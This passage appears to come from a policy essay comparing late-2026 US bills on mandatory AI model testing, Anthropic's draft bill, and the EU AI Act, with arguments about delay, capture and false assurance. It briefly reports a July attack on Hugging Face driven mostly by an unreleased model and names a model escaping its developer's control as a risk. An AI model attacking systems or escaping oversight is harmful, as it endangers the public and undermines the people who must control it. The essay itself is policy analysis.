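By early December 2026, members of Congress had several proposals for mandatory testing. The proposals differ most in what happens when the evidence is unclear. Some require the developer to show that a model is acceptable, while others require the government to show that it is dangerous.

| Proposal | Who examines the model | Rule on release |
|---|---|---|
| Order of 2 June 2026 | Government, if the developer agrees | No approval needed |
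| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Not allowed without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government staff inside the company | Model must meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Developer must generally follow the NSA's recommendations, unless the government misses its deadline |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Allowed unless the government blocks it |
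| Anthropic's draft bill | Registered evaluators, whom the developer may pay | Allowed unless a federal judge orders a halt |

Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, is the bill closest to a building permit. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act, a draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, the strongest of the bills. Under this draft, government evaluators would test models before internal use and before release. The July attack on Hugging Face came mostly from an unreleased model, so a review tied only to release would have come too late. The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models become more capable and require human oversight of AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

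Most of the SAFE Act would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call a very long wait. Their concern is reasonable given the pace of AI, but Britain's building regulator had about 17 months between the passage of its Act and the start of its approvals and still wasn't ready. The draft partly addresses the delay by giving the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately.

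Gottheimer introduced the American AI Security Act with Representative Mike Lawler on 10 November. The bill would give the NSA 30 days, extendable by 30, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. According to MeriTalk, a developer could go ahead if the government failed to finish in time.

American drug law once had a similar rule. Under a 1938 act, a new drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept it off the market by repeatedly declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. Congress abolished the automatic approval in 1962. A deadline protects developers from the kind of delay Britain has seen, but it also means an understaffed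 agency approves models by doing nothing. The deadline's effect would depend heavily on whether the NSA could pause it when a developer withheld information.

The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. WLRN reports that the original version would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". In the July text (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026), a catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not signed on to the new version. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the revision would add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help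 to build their successors.

Anthropic's draft has the same numerical thresholds but sets more conditions for government action. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. To halt a model, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order, and no other part of the government could suspend one. By contrast, a building official can close a building with an unsafe balcony without first predicting 50 casualties or going to court.

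In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill might make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is today. No judge had to approve the export restrictions in June, which supports his argument. But Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier companies had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA.

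Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since gone further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes an outline he published on 30 November, which includes risk assessments before training, independent testing with a government power to block models, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a powerful new model to build the next one. The wait makes sense for anyone who doubts the tests, because it gives people time to find problems without officials having to set a pass mark. Demis Hassabis's standards body would start with voluntary access, so it would not bind a developer that refused.

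The bills also differ on state law. The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing their own rules on audits, incident reports and disclosure of risks. Trahan's revision would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Florida's building code similarly sets a statewide minimum, with stricter rules where the danger is greater. But hurricanes threaten some counties more than others, while a chatbot is equally available in all of them, so there is less reason for AI rules to vary by place.

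None of these bills is likely to become law soon. Any that Congress doesn't pass by early January will lapse, and sponsors must reintroduce them. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Trump, who in September called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", could veto a mandate. Overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, so even united Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

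### What Europe can do

The European Union's AI Act is already binding, but it doesn't require developers to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model. Developers of the most powerful models, normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must notify the European Commission, test their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

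The Commission's powers resemble a car regulator's more than a building inspector's. They are still stronger than the US government's under the June order, because European developers have a legal duty to test and the Commission can act on the results without relying on an export law.

### The case against a mandate

Opponents can say that existing laws are enough. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, is the best-known businessman associated with this view. Senator Elizabeth Warren, quoted by WPXI, said he might keep arguing against "meaningful regulations" for his company. She was attacking him, so he would probably put it differently.

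A stronger case against mandatory testing would be that it mostly adds cost and paperwork, because existing law can already be used against dangerous models. A company whose model breaks into computers or injures people already faces lawsuits, and California has brought one against OpenAI. The government also stopped two of Anthropic's models within days without any new law. But the export controls it used contain no safety standard, so a developer can't use them to work out in advance which models officials will accept. Even a company that dislikes regulation might still prefer a written rule to another stoppage like the one in June. Lawsuits also provide less protection against the largest dangers, because no company could pay for the damage.

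Opponents also warn of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors. Trump has questioned whether this applies to AI, asking when an industry's leaders had ever called for rules that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". But AI leaders may not expect the rules to ruin them. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported federal regulation of tobacco in 2009, while rivals complained that the law would protect its lead.

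Anthropic has likewise drafted a bill to regulate itself, but the bill would exempt small start-ups, which makes simple protectionism a less likely explanation. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind the draft would cover only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.

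Companies can also influence policy when there is no mandate. Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). After industry representatives objected to the delay that the draft's 90-day review would cause, the review was cut to 30 days (EDUCAUSE, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*). The risk of capture is a good reason to make a regulator's staff, budget and test results independent of the companies, but not a reason to let companies regulate themselves.

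False assurance is a more serious objection, because it applies even to an honest regulator. In 1912 the Titanic carried more lifeboats than British law required. Officials had written the rules in 1894 for much smaller ships, and had set the same minimum for every ship over 10,000 tons. The Titanic measured about 46,000 tons. Its lifeboats had room for 1,178 of the roughly 2,200 people on board, and about 1,500 died.

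AI changes faster than ships did, so a fixed set of tests would go out of date sooner. A regulator could reduce the danger by revising the tests often and reporting what it tested for instead of declaring a model safe. Companies would probably still advertise the approval, as Kingspan did with its single fire test.

The last objection is delay, which harms people who would have benefited from the product. If a developer replaces a model after a year, a 60-day review takes up a sixth of the model's useful life. The loss is greater if each update needs its own review. The American AI Security Act would cover substantial modifications as well as new models, so a developer that substantially modified its model every two months could always have a version waiting for approval.

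Some of those modifications would make the model safer. A developer might have to leave a known jailbreak open for weeks while the NSA reviewed the repair, much as residents of British towers have had to live with dangerous cladding while the regulator considered plans to remove it. Lawmakers could avoid this by letting developers release urgent safety repairs at once and reviewing them afterwards, but they would need to define a safety repair narrowly enough that a company could not release a new product as one.
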